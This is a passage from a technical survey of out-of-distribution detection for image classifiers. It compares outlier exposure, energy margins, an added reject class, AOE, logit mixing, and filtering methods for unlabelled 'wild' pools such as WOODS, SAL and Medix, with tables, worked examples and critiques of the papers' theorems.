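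How well networks extrapolate depends heavily on the test images. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with nearly nine million OpenImages photographs as outliers. On new OpenImages photographs, FPR95 was 1.3%, compared with 80.8% for a classifier trained without outliers. On CIFAR-10 images, which also show unknown classes, FPR95 was 84.6%, slightly worse than the 80.6% without outliers. The network had learned to recognise OpenImages photographs almost perfectly, but this did not help it detect unknown classes that look like the known ones.

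### The energy margin loss

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, make use of the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. They define the energy of an image, in its simplest form, as

$$E(x) = -\ln\sum_k e^{l_k}$$

Energy is low when at least one logit is large. The logits (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10) give identical probabilities, but their energies are −2.24 and −12.24. In one example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number had top probabilities of 1.00 and 0.99, which are hard to separate, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. Using energy instead of the top probability as the detection score, without retraining, lowered average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 from 51.0% to 33.0%.

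Their training loss widens this difference. To the ordinary cross-entropy they add, with a weight of 0.1,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\big[\max(0,\,E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\max(0,\,m_{\text{out}} - E(x))^2\big]$$

This penalises ID images with energy above $m_{\text{in}}$ and outliers with energy below $m_{\text{out}}$. The margin $m_{\text{in}}$ has to be the lower of the two for a gap to open between them. (The candidate values in the paper appear the other way round, probably by mistake.)

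With $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$, an ID image with energy −20 has a loss of $3^2 = 9$. An outlier with logits (12, 10, 10) has a loss of $7.24^2 \approx 52$, and gradient descent lowers all three of its logits, the largest one fastest. The dog, an outlier with logits (2, 0, 0), has zero loss because its energy is already above −5, even though its top probability is 79%. A classifier trained this way can still assign a high top probability to an outlier, so the detector has to use the energy instead.

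Bitterwolf and colleagues also derive the ideal output for this method. The ideal energy is $r(x)\,m_{\text{in}} + (1 - r(x))\,m_{\text{out}}$, with $\lambda = 1$ in $r$, so an image with equal density under both sources gets an energy of −14. The ideal class probabilities are $p(k \mid x)$, not flattened towards uniform. The classifier can match both because adding a constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities.

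Liu and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 3.3% on CIFAR-10 after this fine-tuning, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure. On CIFAR-100, they report an average 10.6 points lower than with outlier exposure. The advantage disappeared in a later comparison, described below, that used a different pool of outlier images.

### An added "none of these" class

Another option is to add an extra class to the classifier, label every outlier with it, and train with ordinary cross-entropy over $K + 1$ classes. In the ideal case, the new class gets probability $1 - r(x)$, and known class $k$ gets $r(x)\,p(k \mid x)$. The detection score can be one minus the new class's probability, which equals $r(x)$ and so depends only on the density comparison, or the highest probability among the known classes, which equals $r(x)\max_k p(k \mid x)$ and so also falls when the class is unclear.

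A thought experiment by Bitterwolf and colleagues shows a case where the added class has a clear advantage. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin, but half the training photographs show the side that is the same in every country. The outliers are poker chips. With 20 countries, the best prediction for the common side is 5% for each. Outlier exposure trains the network to give poker chips 5% for each country too, so no threshold on its confidence can separate them from coins showing the common side. With an added class, the probability of "none of these" is close to 0 for the coin and close to 1 for the chip. The highest probability among the countries also separates them, because it is 5% for the coin and almost zero for the chip.

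Li and colleagues object to this confusion between uncertainty about which class fits and uncertainty about whether any class fits. They argue that an added class, which they used in their keyboard-and-porcupine experiment, does not remove it. The coin example shows that an added class can remove the confusion for inputs like those in the pool. But for inputs unlike both the pool and the known classes, the added class's output depends on extrapolation as much as confidence does.

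Hendrycks and colleagues had found that classifiers with a reject class were less competitive. Bitterwolf and colleagues later compared the methods using the same type of network and the same OpenImages pool. The table gives FPR95 in percent. The averages cover seven test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, and the middle columns show the CIFAR-10 classifier's results on two of its seven sets.

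| Training | Detection score | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100 images as OOD | House numbers as OOD | CIFAR-100, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | top probability | 53.0 | 60.4 | 47.9 | 67.6 |
| Outlier exposure | top probability | 15.2 | 54.1 | 9.6 | 35.0 |
| Energy margins | energy | 18.6 | 65.6 | 10.4 | 35.9 |
| Added class | one minus its probability | 18.8 | 72.0 | 2.4 | 31.1 |
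| Added class | top known-class probability | 16.5 | 55.2 | 7.5 | 33.3 |

In theory, energy and the added class's probability depend only on $r$. On CIFAR-100 images, which resemble the known classes more than house numbers do, both scores did worse than a classifier trained without outliers. This is probably because these images look more like the ID images than like the pool, which makes $r$ high, while the classifier's uncertainty about their class still helps detect them. On house numbers, the added class's probability was the best score by a wide margin.

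The energy result may be somewhat unfair, since that network had ten passes of fine-tuning while the others trained with outliers from the start. It also lost accuracy on the known classes, at 73.5% on CIFAR-100 against 77.2% for outlier exposure. (Accuracy on known classes in an unfamiliar style is a separate matter, covered in the section on testing.)

Ordinary outlier exposure is a reasonable default when nearly every ID image clearly shows one class, since it needs no new output and no margins. An added class is preferable when many ID images are ambiguous, and one trained network provides both scores. The added class's probability is the natural score if the expected OOD images resemble the outlier pool. The energy loss suits a classifier that is already trained and whose class probabilities must stay sharp even on borderline images, provided there is time to tune two margins and check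 the accuracy afterwards.

When the kind of OOD image is unknown, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend using the added class together with the top known-class probability. This method's FPR95 averaged 19.6% over five combinations of datasets, compared with 19.5% for outlier exposure. Cases like the coins therefore support the recommendation more than the benchmark results do.

Their other recommended design replaces the added class with a separate yes-or-no output for whether an image is ID, trained alongside the class outputs. This design can learn from unlabelled ID images, and it beat outlier exposure when only 10% of the ID images were labelled. The yes-or-no output also works better when it shares a network with the class outputs. On CIFAR-10, its FPR95 was 19.6% in a shared network and 23.5% in a network of its own.

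The shared network's class outputs also improved. FPR95 for their top probability fell from 53.0% to 29.3%, although no loss had penalised their confidence on outliers. The outliers must have changed the underlying features, which the losses in later sections are designed to change directly. On CIFAR-100, however, FPR95 fell only from 67.6% to 67.2%, so the effect is not dependable.

### Softer targets for outliers

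Outlier exposure usually leaves some overlap between the confidence scores of ID and OOD images. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2024) show this for CIFAR-100 and a set of scene photographs in *Margin-bounded Confidence Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They add a penalty for batches in which the ID images' confidence does not exceed the outliers' by a set margin. As printed, their formula sums squared differences in confidence over 128 × 128 pairs of images but divides by only 128, so the penalty would vanish once the ID images' confidence typically exceeded the outliers' by about 0.08, even with the largest margin they tried.

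Wan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AOE*, argue that the uniform target already flattens predictions on outliers too much. A school bus resembles a truck more than it does a cat, and a uniform target trains the network to ignore this. They call the loss of such differences between logits "over-softening". Their method, adaptive confidence outlier exposure (AOE), replaces the uniform target with a flattened copy of the network's own prediction, made by dividing the logits by a temperature $T$ greater than 1 before applying softmax.

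For the dog with logits (2, 0, 0) and $T = 2$, the target is the softmax of (1, 0, 0), which is about (0.576, 0.212, 0.212). If we hold the target fixed during the step, the gradient is (0.211, −0.105, −0.105), less than half as large as with a uniform target. A step of size 1 then cuts the car logit's lead over the other two from 2 to 1.68, compared with 1.32 for the uniform target.

The network learns the temperature $T$ during training, within a range from 1 to 10. One loss term pushes the flattened prediction towards the uniform distribution, which favours a high $T$. Another pulls the flattened prediction and the network's output closer together, which favours a $T$ near 1. The joint version updates $T$ and the network's weights at the same time, while the alternating version updates them in turn. After training, the detector discards $T$.

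Wan and colleagues tested AOE on the OpenOOD benchmark with ResNet-18 networks. The table gives FPR95 in percent.

| ID set and test | Outlier exposure | AOE, alternating | AOE, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 19.8 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 13.1 | 11.9 | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 30.7 | 30.6 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 54.8 | 45.7 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes, near | 52.6 | 50.5 | 50.8 |
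| ImageNet, 200 classes, far | 35.2 | 34.6 | 33.1 |

Both versions beat outlier exposure on every row. The abstract's figures are slightly flattering because they use the better version's result on each test. Most of the gains are around two points, which is respectable on the ImageNet benchmark, where outlier exposure lowered near-OOD FPR95 by only 2.3 points compared with training without outliers. Adding AOE to methods that alter the outliers also helped. With DAL on CIFAR-100, for example, it lowered far-OOD FPR95 from 47.3% to 41.6%.

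Most of the large gain on CIFAR-100 comes from one test set. In the joint version, FPR95 on house numbers fell from 51.8% to 24.7%, which accounts for 6.8 of the 8.7 points gained, and the house-number FPR95 varied by about ten points between runs. With a WideResNet instead of ResNet-18, the far-OOD gain shrank to 1.3 points. Results differ even more between the near-OOD test sets for CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure had an FPR95 of 0.2% on Tiny ImageNet, whose images come from the same source as the pool, and 61.3% on CIFAR-10.

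### Testing AOE's theorems

The theory behind AOE is weaker than its results. Its main theorem concerns the separation $\Delta$, the average top probability of ID images minus that of OOD images. Leaving out a remainder term, the bound is

$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_i}} - g(\mu_o) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g'(\mu_o)\,v_o^2, \qquad g(t) = \frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-t}}$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\mu_o$ are the average gaps between the two largest logits for ID and OOD images, $v_o^2$ is the variance of the OOD gap, and $g'$ is the slope of $g$. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which a moderate reduction of the OOD gap helps and an excessive one hurts.

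The formula does not support that reading. The function $g$ increases with the gap, and the variance term can only lower the bound, so the bound is highest when $\mu_o$ and $v_o^2$ are both zero, as they are for uniform outputs. With ten classes, the two OOD terms subtract a total of 0.10 at uniform outputs and 0.32 at an average gap of 1 with a variance of 1. Even if the bound did fall near uniform outputs, that would prove little, because it is only an upper bound. The derivation also replaces a second-order coefficient with a larger one where the inequality needs a smaller one, and moves the difference into the remainder.

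Another theorem is that a softened target shrinks the gap between the top two logits less than a uniform target does. The dog example is consistent with this, but the theorem covers only a single step and assumes the logits can move freely. A prediction equals its softened copy only if the temperature $T$ is 1 or all the logits are equal. With any fixed temperature above 1, repeated steps on an outlier would therefore end at uniform probabilities, as in ordinary outlier exposure, but more slowly. In the joint version, the term that draws the softened prediction towards uniform also acts on the network's weights, so training still partly pushes the network towards uniform predictions on outliers.

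The learned temperature usually settled between 1.5 and 2, then drifted down towards the end of training, which weakens the effect of the softened target. AOE may therefore work partly as outlier exposure with a weaker penalty that decreases over time. Comparing it with ordinary outlier exposure under a decreasing $\lambda$ would test this.

The remaining theorem is meant to show that softened targets are closer than uniform ones to the "true" relation between an outlier and the known classes. The proof defines this relation as the network's own prediction plus a little random noise, so it shows that the prediction resembles a flattened copy of itself. It does not establish whether school buses resemble trucks. With so little noise, the unflattened prediction is closest to the defined relation. For logits of (2, 0, 0), the theorem's formula gives a best temperature of 0.98, which is outside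 the range the theorem assumes.

An experiment with random targets raises further doubt that AOE works by capturing which classes an outlier resembles. On CIFAR-100, random soft labels for the outliers, which contain no such information, lowered far-OOD FPR95 from 54.8% to 50.2%, about half of AOE's gain. If training draws new random labels at every step without favouring any class, their expected loss has the same minimum as outlier exposure. The improvement may then come from noise during training or from chance, since results varied by several points between runs. AOE did better than random labels on most tests, so the similarity between outliers and classes may still contribute. Wan and colleagues expect little benefit when the outliers are far from every known class, because the softened targets are then almost uniform.

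### Mixing logits

MixOE, described in the previous section, blends the pixels of an ID image and an outlier. Shinohara, Fukuda and Aizawa (2025), in *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection*, blend their logits instead:

$$\tilde{l} = w\,l(x_{\text{in}}) + (1-w)\,l(x_{\text{out}})$$

The target follows MixOE's rule, which assigns the correct class a probability of about 0.67 with three classes and $w = 0.5$. One variant adds a consistency term, the distance between the blended logits of the two images and the logits the network computes for the blended image. This term penalises sudden jumps in the output as one image fades into the other.

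They fine-tuned ResNet-50 classifiers for birds, aircraft and butterflies. The outliers were web photographs, and the OOD images came from classes held out of training. The table gives FPR95 in percent with $w$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the setting they use for their main comparison.

| Method | Birds | Aircraft | Butterflies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel mixing (MixOE) | 3.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Logit mixing | 12.8 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
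| Pixel mixing with consistency | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Logit mixing with consistency | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Logit mixing alone was worse than pixel mixing on all three datasets, possibly because it limits the classifier's confidence on ID images. For example, with three classes, $w = 0.5$ and equal logits for the outlier, the blend matches its target when the classifier's confidence on the ID image is only 89%, so the loss penalises higher confidence. The consistency term accounts for most of the improvement, and the two kinds of mixing perform about equally well when it is included.

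These error rates are surprisingly low for unfamiliar species and aircraft, since Wang, Vaze and Han found that outlier exposure did harm on such inputs. The differences between rows are therefore more informative than the absolute values. The consistency term also lowered classification accuracy on birds, from 84.9% to 79.6% with pixel mixing and from 82.8% to 81.5% with logit mixing.

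## Training when the unlabelled pool also holds ID images

The losses in the previous section treat every image in the pool as an outlier. That rules out the cheapest pool available, the stream of images that a classifier receives once it is in use. These images cost almost nothing to collect and come from the right source, but many of them show known classes, and nobody has sorted them. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*, call such images wild data and model them as a mixture:

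$$P_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)P_{\text{in}} + \pi P_{\text{out}}$$

$P_{\text{in}}$ is the distribution of ID images, $P_{\text{out}}$ is the distribution of the OOD images in the pool, and $\pi$ is the fraction of the pool that is OOD. At $\pi = 0.1$, a pool of 10,000 images holds about 9,000 ID images and 1,000 OOD images.

The formula assumes that the pool's ID images look like the labelled ones. If the labelled photographs date from summer and the pool from winter, a truck in snow fits neither part of the mixture. (UDG, PSA and SCONE also learn from mixed pools but deal with differences in style, so they belong to the section on image style.)

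### Treating the whole pool as outliers

Suppose someone applies outlier exposure to a wild pool anyway. The formula for the ideal output still holds, with the density of the whole pool in place of the outlier density. Take $\lambda = 0.5$, $\pi = 0.1$, 100 classes, and an ID image that clearly shows one class and resembles no outlier. Such images are 0.9 times as dense in the pool as in the labelled set, so the ideal confidence is

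$$\frac{1 + 0.5 \times 0.9/100}{1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.69$$

With a clean pool it would be 1.

Lower confidence does no harm by itself, because the ideal order of images with equally clear classes stays the same, and a typical outlier still gets 1%. But images in between become harder to separate from ID images. An image with a clear class that is equally dense among ID images and outliers has an ideal confidence of 67% with either pool. This is 33 points below a typical ID image with a clean pool, but only about two points below with the wild pool. A network trained on limited data can easily be wrong by two points.

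Katz-Samuels and colleagues measured how much ID images in the unlabelled pool harm detection on CIFAR-10. They used 25,000 images as labelled data and mixed the other 25,000 with the 300K random images in different proportions. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over six test sets, and includes their own method, WOODS, described below.

| OOD share of the pool | Outlier exposure | Energy margins | WOODS |
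|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 5.7 |
| 0.2 | 14.1 | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| 0.1 | 17.7 | 12.7 | 8.9 |
| 0.05 | 21.7 | 17.0 | 11.8 |

Contamination probably doesn't account for the whole increase. A lower OOD share also means fewer outliers in each training batch, and WOODS also got worse even though it allows for ID images in the pool. Classification accuracy barely changed. With outlier exposure, it was 94.6% on the clean pool and 94.4% at an OOD share of 0.05, so someone who checked only accuracy would miss the problem.

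### WOODS: limits on the labelled images

WOODS trains the detector to accept as few pool images as possible, while rejecting at most a share $\alpha$ of the labelled ID images and keeping the classification loss at or below $\tau$. It does this without identifying which pool images are outliers.

To see why this works, write $A_{\text{in}}$ and $A_{\text{out}}$ for the shares of ID images and outliers that the detector accepts. The share of the pool it accepts is

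$$A_{\text{wild}} = (1-\pi)A_{\text{in}} + \pi A_{\text{out}}$$

The first limit keeps $A_{\text{in}}$ at or above $1-\alpha$. Once the detector rejects as many ID images as this limit allows, it can lower the total only by rejecting outliers.

Suppose the pool of 10,000 contains 9,000 ID images and 1,000 outliers, and a detector may reject at most $\alpha = 0.05$ of the labelled ID images. A detector that accepts 95% of ID images and 60% of outliers accepts 8,550 + 600 = 9,150 pool images. One that accepts 95% and 20% accepts 8,750, so the better detector can be identified by its smaller count, without any labels for the pool. A detector that rejected half of the ID images and half of the outliers would accept only 5,000, but it would exceed the limit on the labelled images. The method doesn't require the value of $\pi$.

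The method becomes more fragile as $\pi$ falls. If the detector accepts one percentage point fewer of the pool's ID images than of the labelled ones, the number of pool images it accepts drops by 90, the same drop as if it rejected nine percent of the outliers. Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a bound for two known classes in which the detector's excess loss on outliers grows with the sampling error divided by $\pi$. The same sampling error therefore adds ten times as much to the bound at $\pi = 0.1$ as it would with a clean pool.

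Counts of accepted images have no useful gradient, so WOODS replaces them with a smooth function of the energy, whose steepness the network learns. It enforces the limits with the augmented Lagrangian method, which converts each limit into a penalty and adjusts the penalty's strength after every pass through the data. If the loss exceeds a limit by more than a set tolerance, the penalty becomes steeper. In the experiments, $\tau$ was twice the loss of the already trained classifier, and both $\alpha$ and the tolerance were 0.05. Because the tolerance was as large as the limit on ID rejections, the guarantee is looser in practice than in theory.

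### SAL: filtering the pool by gradients

The alternative is to pick out likely outliers first and train on those. Du, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, do this with a method called SAL, short for Separate And Learn. It relies on gradients. The gradient of an image's loss is a list of numbers, one per network weight, giving the rate at which the loss would change with that weight. SAL uses the weights of the penultimate layer and proceeds as follows:

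1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID images alone.
2. Compute the gradient for each labelled image and average the results. This average is the reference gradient.
3. For each pool image, use the classifier's own prediction as the label, compute the gradient and subtract the reference. The resulting vectors form the gradient matrix.
4. Find the top singular vector of the matrix, which is the direction along which the squared projections of these vectors have the largest sum.
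5. Score each pool image by its squared projection onto that direction, and select the images that score above a threshold. A typical threshold leaves 95% of the labelled ID images below it.
6. Train a yes-or-no output to separate the labelled ID images from the selected ones, alongside the usual classification loss. This output is the detector.

Suppose gradients had only two components and, after subtracting the reference, lay near (0, 0) for most ID images and near (3, 4) for most outliers. The top singular vector is then close to (0.6, 0.8). An outlier at (3, 4) has a projection of 5 and a score of 25, while an ID image at (0.2, −0.1) has a projection of 0.04 and a score of 0.0016. But the filter misses a rare outlier at (4, −3), because its projection is zero even though its gradient is just as large.

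Adding more directions didn't help with this. Du and colleagues tested it with CIFAR-100 as the ID set and Textures, a collection of surface patterns, as the outliers. FPR95 rose from 5.7% with one direction to 7.8% when they averaged the scores over six. The extra directions probably capture ordinary variation among ID images.

The filter can also miss outliers that have small gradients. SAL uses the network's own prediction as the label, and the cross-entropy gradient is near zero when the network gives that label a probability close to one. An outlier classified as a truck with high confidence therefore has a small gradient, as an ordinary truck image does. Predicted labels still work far better than random ones. On CIFAR-100, average FPR95 was 1.9% with predicted labels for the pool images and 57.4% with random labels.

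The final detector performs much better than the filter that selects its training outliers. When Du and colleagues applied the gradient score directly to test images, without the yes-or-no output, average FPR95 on CIFAR-100 was 33.6%. The detector can learn what the selected outliers have in common and use this to recognise outliers that the score would miss.

### How pure is the selected set?

With CIFAR-100 and Textures at $\pi = 0.1$, SAL's filter wrongly selected 3.7% of the pool's ID images and missed 30% of its outliers. In a pool of 10,000, these rates give 700 selected outliers and 333 selected ID images, so about 68% of the selected set is OOD, compared with 10% of the pool. Du and colleagues also report the two error rates for other OOD shares, and the same calculation gives the following table. The last column is the final detector's FPR95, in percent.

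| OOD share | Outliers selected | ID images selected | Share of selection that is OOD | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 315 of 500 | 295 of 9,500 | 52% | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 700 of 1,000 | 333 of 9,000 | 68% | 5.7 |
| 0.2 | 1,560 of 2,000 | 360 of 8,000 | 81% | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 4,000 of 5,000 | 235 of 5,000 | 94% | 5.6 |
| 0.9 | 6,660 of 9,000 | 48 of 1,000 | 99% | 5.9 |

Surprisingly, a selection that is nearly half ID images works as well as an almost pure one, probably because of the metric. Only 3% to 5% of ID images score above the filter's threshold, and these are the unusual ones. A detector trained on the selection may learn to reject them, but under FPR95 it can reject 5% of ID images without worsening the score. The same contamination might do much more harm in an application that has to accept 99% of ID images.

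Filtering would also be harder at lower OOD shares. If the error rates at $\pi = 0.05$ also applied at $\pi = 0.01$, the filter would select 63 outliers and about 307 ID images from a pool of 10,000, so only 17% of the selection would be OOD. Unknown classes may well make up as little as 1% of the inputs to many deployed classifiers.

### Testing SAL's conditions

Du and colleagues back the filter with a theorem. Leaving out terms that shrink as the labelled set and the pool grow, it bounds the share of ID images wrongly selected and the share of outliers missed, with probability at least 0.9:

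$$\text{ERR}_{\text{in}} \le \frac{8\beta R^*}{T}, \qquad \text{ERR}_{\text{out}} \le \frac{\max(0,\,1-\Delta/\pi)}{1-T/M}, \qquad \Delta = 0.98\,\eta^2\zeta^2 - 8\beta R^*$$

Here $R^*$ is the lowest ID risk, or expected classification loss on ID images, that any network of the chosen type can reach. The constant $\beta$ limits how fast gradients change as the weights change, $T$ is the filter's threshold, and $M$ is the largest possible score. The discrepancy $\zeta$ is a lower bound on the distance between the average gradient of ID images and that of the pool, and must hold for every network with a low enough ID risk. The proof works for any $\eta$ between 0 and 1 for which $(1-\eta)^2\zeta^2$ exceeds $8\beta R^*$.

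The bound on missed outliers is zero when $\Delta$ is at least $\pi$. Du and colleagues show that this is possible if

$$\zeta \ge 2.011\sqrt{8\beta R^*} + 1.011\sqrt{\pi}$$

With zero ID risk, the discrepancy must be at least about 0.32 when $\pi = 0.1$ and 0.71 when $\pi = 0.5$. Du and colleagues measured 2.49 with CIFAR-100 and Textures, which looks comfortably above both minimums.

However, the margin depends on the ID risk. Du and colleagues set the first term to zero because large networks can reach very low risk. At $\pi = 0.5$, a discrepancy of 2.49 satisfies the condition only if $8\beta R^*$ is below about 0.78. They give no value for $\beta$, and their CIFAR-100 classifier labelled only about 74% of test images correctly, so its own expected loss was well above zero. They also measured the discrepancy on a trained network, but the theorem requires a large enough discrepancy for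 every network with low risk.

The condition is also harder to meet at low OOD shares than it appears from the formula. Only the outliers make the pool's average gradient differ from the ID average, so the discrepancy is at most $\pi$ times the distance between the average ID gradient and the average outlier gradient. With zero ID risk, that distance must be at least $1.011/\sqrt{\pi}$, which is 1.4 at $\pi = 0.5$, 3.2 at $\pi = 0.1$ and 10.1 at $\pi = 0.01$. The measured discrepancy of 2.49 implies a distance of about 5. If that distance stayed the same, the condition would hold at $\pi = 0.1$ but fail below about $\pi = 0.04$.

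The observed errors are a more direct test. If the condition held with zero ID risk, both bounds would be zero apart from the omitted terms, yet the filter missed 30% of the outliers at $\pi = 0.1$. The omitted terms may be large, because the theorem requires the labelled set to grow in proportion to the number of network weights, and modern networks often have more weights than training images. The theory correctly predicts the general pattern, in which the share of outliers missed first falls and then rises as $\pi$ grows. The measured share fell from 37% at $\pi = 0.05$ to 20% at 0.5, then rose to 29% at 1.0.

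A further theorem shows how the filter's errors affect the final detector. One of its terms is proportional to $R^*(1-\pi)/\pi$, so all else equal, the ID risk is weighted nine times as heavily at $\pi = 0.1$ as at $\pi = 0.5$.

### Medix: a median instead of a singular vector

*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) keeps SAL's reference gradient and final training stage but changes the filter. It summarises the pool's gradients by their coordinate-wise median, which is the median of each component taken separately. The aim is to find the part of the pool whose median is closest to the reference gradient and treat the rest as outliers.

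Suppose the reference value for one component is 0 and five pool images have values of −1, 0, 1, 8 and 9. The median is 1 and the mean is 3.4, so the two outliers, 8 and 9, distort the median much less than the mean. Removing the 9 lowers the median to 0.5, which is closer to the reference, so that image is likely an outlier. Removing the ID image at −1 raises the median to 4.5, further from the reference.

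Removing the 8 instead of the 9 also gives 0.5. In any one component, the change in the median depends only on which side of it the removed image was on, not on how far away it was. This protects the filter from a few extreme gradients, but it also discards information that SAL uses. Medix has to recover that information by combining many components.

Medix removes images greedily because checking every possible subset would take far too long. It measures how much closer the median moves to the reference when each image is removed on its own, then discards the $k$ images whose removal brings it closest. It repeats this until the improvement falls below a tolerance. Filtering about 15,000 images took 75 to 91 minutes on an A100 data-centre GPU.

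Abbas and colleagues tuned $k$ (from values between 4,000 and 20,000) and the tolerance for the best OOD performance. In a pool with 25,000 outliers, a $k$ of 20,000 would remove most of them in one round if the ranking were good. Tuning $k$ on OOD results therefore uses some information about the number of outliers that a user with an unsorted pool would not have.

They also tested replacing the median filter with one that selected images with a low top softmax probability. On CIFAR-100, this raised FPR95 from 8.0% to 55.5% with Textures as the outliers, and from 0.2% to 35.4% with house numbers. A two-stage method with a poor filter can therefore be much worse than ordinary outlier exposure, which scored 22.9% and 2.9% on the same two tests. This is consistent with SAL's tolerance of impure selections, because a filter based on confidence probably selects many more ID images than the 5%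 that FPR95 allows to be misclassified.

### Medix's bounds are no better than chance

Medix comes with two theorems. They assume that each gradient component is sub-Gaussian, meaning that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution, and the second theorem also requires the average outlier gradient to be far enough from the reference. With $m$ pool images, $d$ gradient components and probability at least $1-\delta$, the bounds are

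$$\text{ERR}_{\text{in}} \le \frac{2}{(1-\pi)^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}} + \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

$$\text{ERR}_{\text{out}} \le 2d\,e^{-(\Delta-\epsilon)^2/2\sigma^2} + \frac{2}{\pi^2}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}} + \frac{1-\pi}{2\pi}$$

In the second bound, $\Delta$ (unrelated to the $\Delta$ in SAL's theorem) measures how far the average outlier gradient is from the reference, $\epsilon$ is the allowed error in the median of the ID images, and $\sigma^2$ limits the spread of the outlier gradients. This bound applies for $\pi$ up to 0.5.

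The last term in each bound depends only on $\pi$, so it remains however large the pool and however distinct the outliers.

| OOD share | $\pi/(1-\pi)$, for ID images | $(1-\pi)/(2\pi)$, for outliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 4.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 1.17 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

An error rate can't exceed one, so a bound of one or more is vacuous. Both terms are below one only when $\pi$ is between 1/3 and 1/2. Medix's experiments use $\pi = 0.5$ by default, which makes the bound for ID images vacuous.

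Even inside that range, the bounds do not show that the filter works, because for every $\pi$ up to 0.5 the two terms are at least as large as the errors of random selection. The theorems cover an idealised filter that is given the number of ID images in the pool and keeps exactly that many images. Choosing that many at random would, on average, discard a share $\pi$ of the ID images and keep a share $1-\pi$ of the outliers. At $\pi = 0.4$ these errors are 0.4 and 0.6, lower than the 0.67 and 0.75 in the table.

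The first bound follows from counting and does not depend on the gradients. If a filter keeps the right number of images, it keeps one outlier for every ID image it discards, so it cannot discard more ID images than there are outliers. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems describe the ideal filter and that only experiments support the greedy one, but the bounds give little information about the ideal filter either. SAL's theory at least allows both errors to approach zero when its conditions hold.

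### Deliberately mislabelling the pool

Another group of methods gives the whole pool a label that is wrong for its ID images, then tracks when the network fits that label on each image. Networks tend to fit correct labels before wrong ones. If a truck in the pool is labelled "car", the label conflicts with thousands of labelled trucks, so the network fits it late. The network fits a dog labelled "car" early because nothing in the labelled set conflicts with that label.

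*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022), first released in 2020, presents an early version of this idea that uses an ensemble. Its motivating example is a hospital that adapts its detector each week to that week's X-rays to notice new diseases. The method fine-tunes several copies of a trained classifier on the labelled images and the whole pool, labelling the pool with a different known class for each copy. Training stops when accuracy on held-out ID images is highest, before the copies have fitted most of the wrong labels.

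The copies should then disagree about outliers and agree about ID images. The detection score is the average distance between pairs of predictions, where the distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between class probabilities. Suppose three copies learn to label the pool "car", "truck" and "motorcycle" respectively, and each gives an image of a dog 90% for its own class and 5% for each of the other two. Every pair then has a distance of (0.85 + 0.85)/2 = 0.85, so the score is 0.85. If all three give the same probabilities for an ID image of a truck, the score is zero.

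Țifrea and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists for a two-layer network when the images form well-separated clusters of similar size. Natural images may not form such clusters, so their experiments are more informative. They took five CIFAR-10 classes as known and the other five as unknown, with equal numbers of ID images and outliers in the pool. Their method's AUROC was 89%, compared with 82% for outlier exposure and 80% for an ordinary ensemble. With 50 known and 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, the figures were 81%, 74% and 78%, respectively. The outlier exposure baseline did not have these mixed pools, so its gap from their method reflects the pool as well as the method.

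*LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the whole pool a single new label, class $K+1$, and so needs only one network. This label is right for the outliers but wrong for the ID images. *LoD* averages each pool image's loss over the course of training, then uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to divide the averages into two groups without a manually chosen threshold. The group with the lower losses becomes the set of outliers.

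Their training batches contain three labelled images for every pool image. At $\pi = 0.1$, if each image counts equally, an ideal classifier gives a clear ID image a probability of 0.9/(3 + 0.9), or 23%, for the new class. In the pool, such an image has a loss of $-\ln 0.23 \approx 1.47$, while a clear outlier has a loss near zero. The printed loss function instead averages the labelled images and the pool separately, which cancels the three-to-one ratio. The probability would then be 47% and the loss 0.75, which is still far enough from zero for clustering to work.

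Geng and colleagues also prove that the two groups have different average losses for a linear classifier and two classes with bell-shaped distributions. Clustering can still fail to separate the groups, because their losses can overlap even when the averages differ. For example, an ID image that looks unlike the labelled ones conflicts with few of them, so its loss may be as low as an outlier's.

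All these filters make a yes-or-no decision about each image. *C-WOE* (Lan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses clustering to give each pool image a weight, which is higher for likely outliers, and updates the weights during training. This should make mistakes about borderline images less harmful.

### Results on CIFAR-100

The results for WOODS, SAL, Medix and LoD come from nearly the same protocol. Half of the CIFAR-100 training images serve as labelled data and the other half go into the pool. The pool's outliers come from one of five other datasets, and the test outliers are different images from that dataset. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over the five datasets.

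| Method | $\pi = 0.1$ | $\pi = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 18.89 | 14.26 |
| Energy margins | 19.72 | 14.70 |
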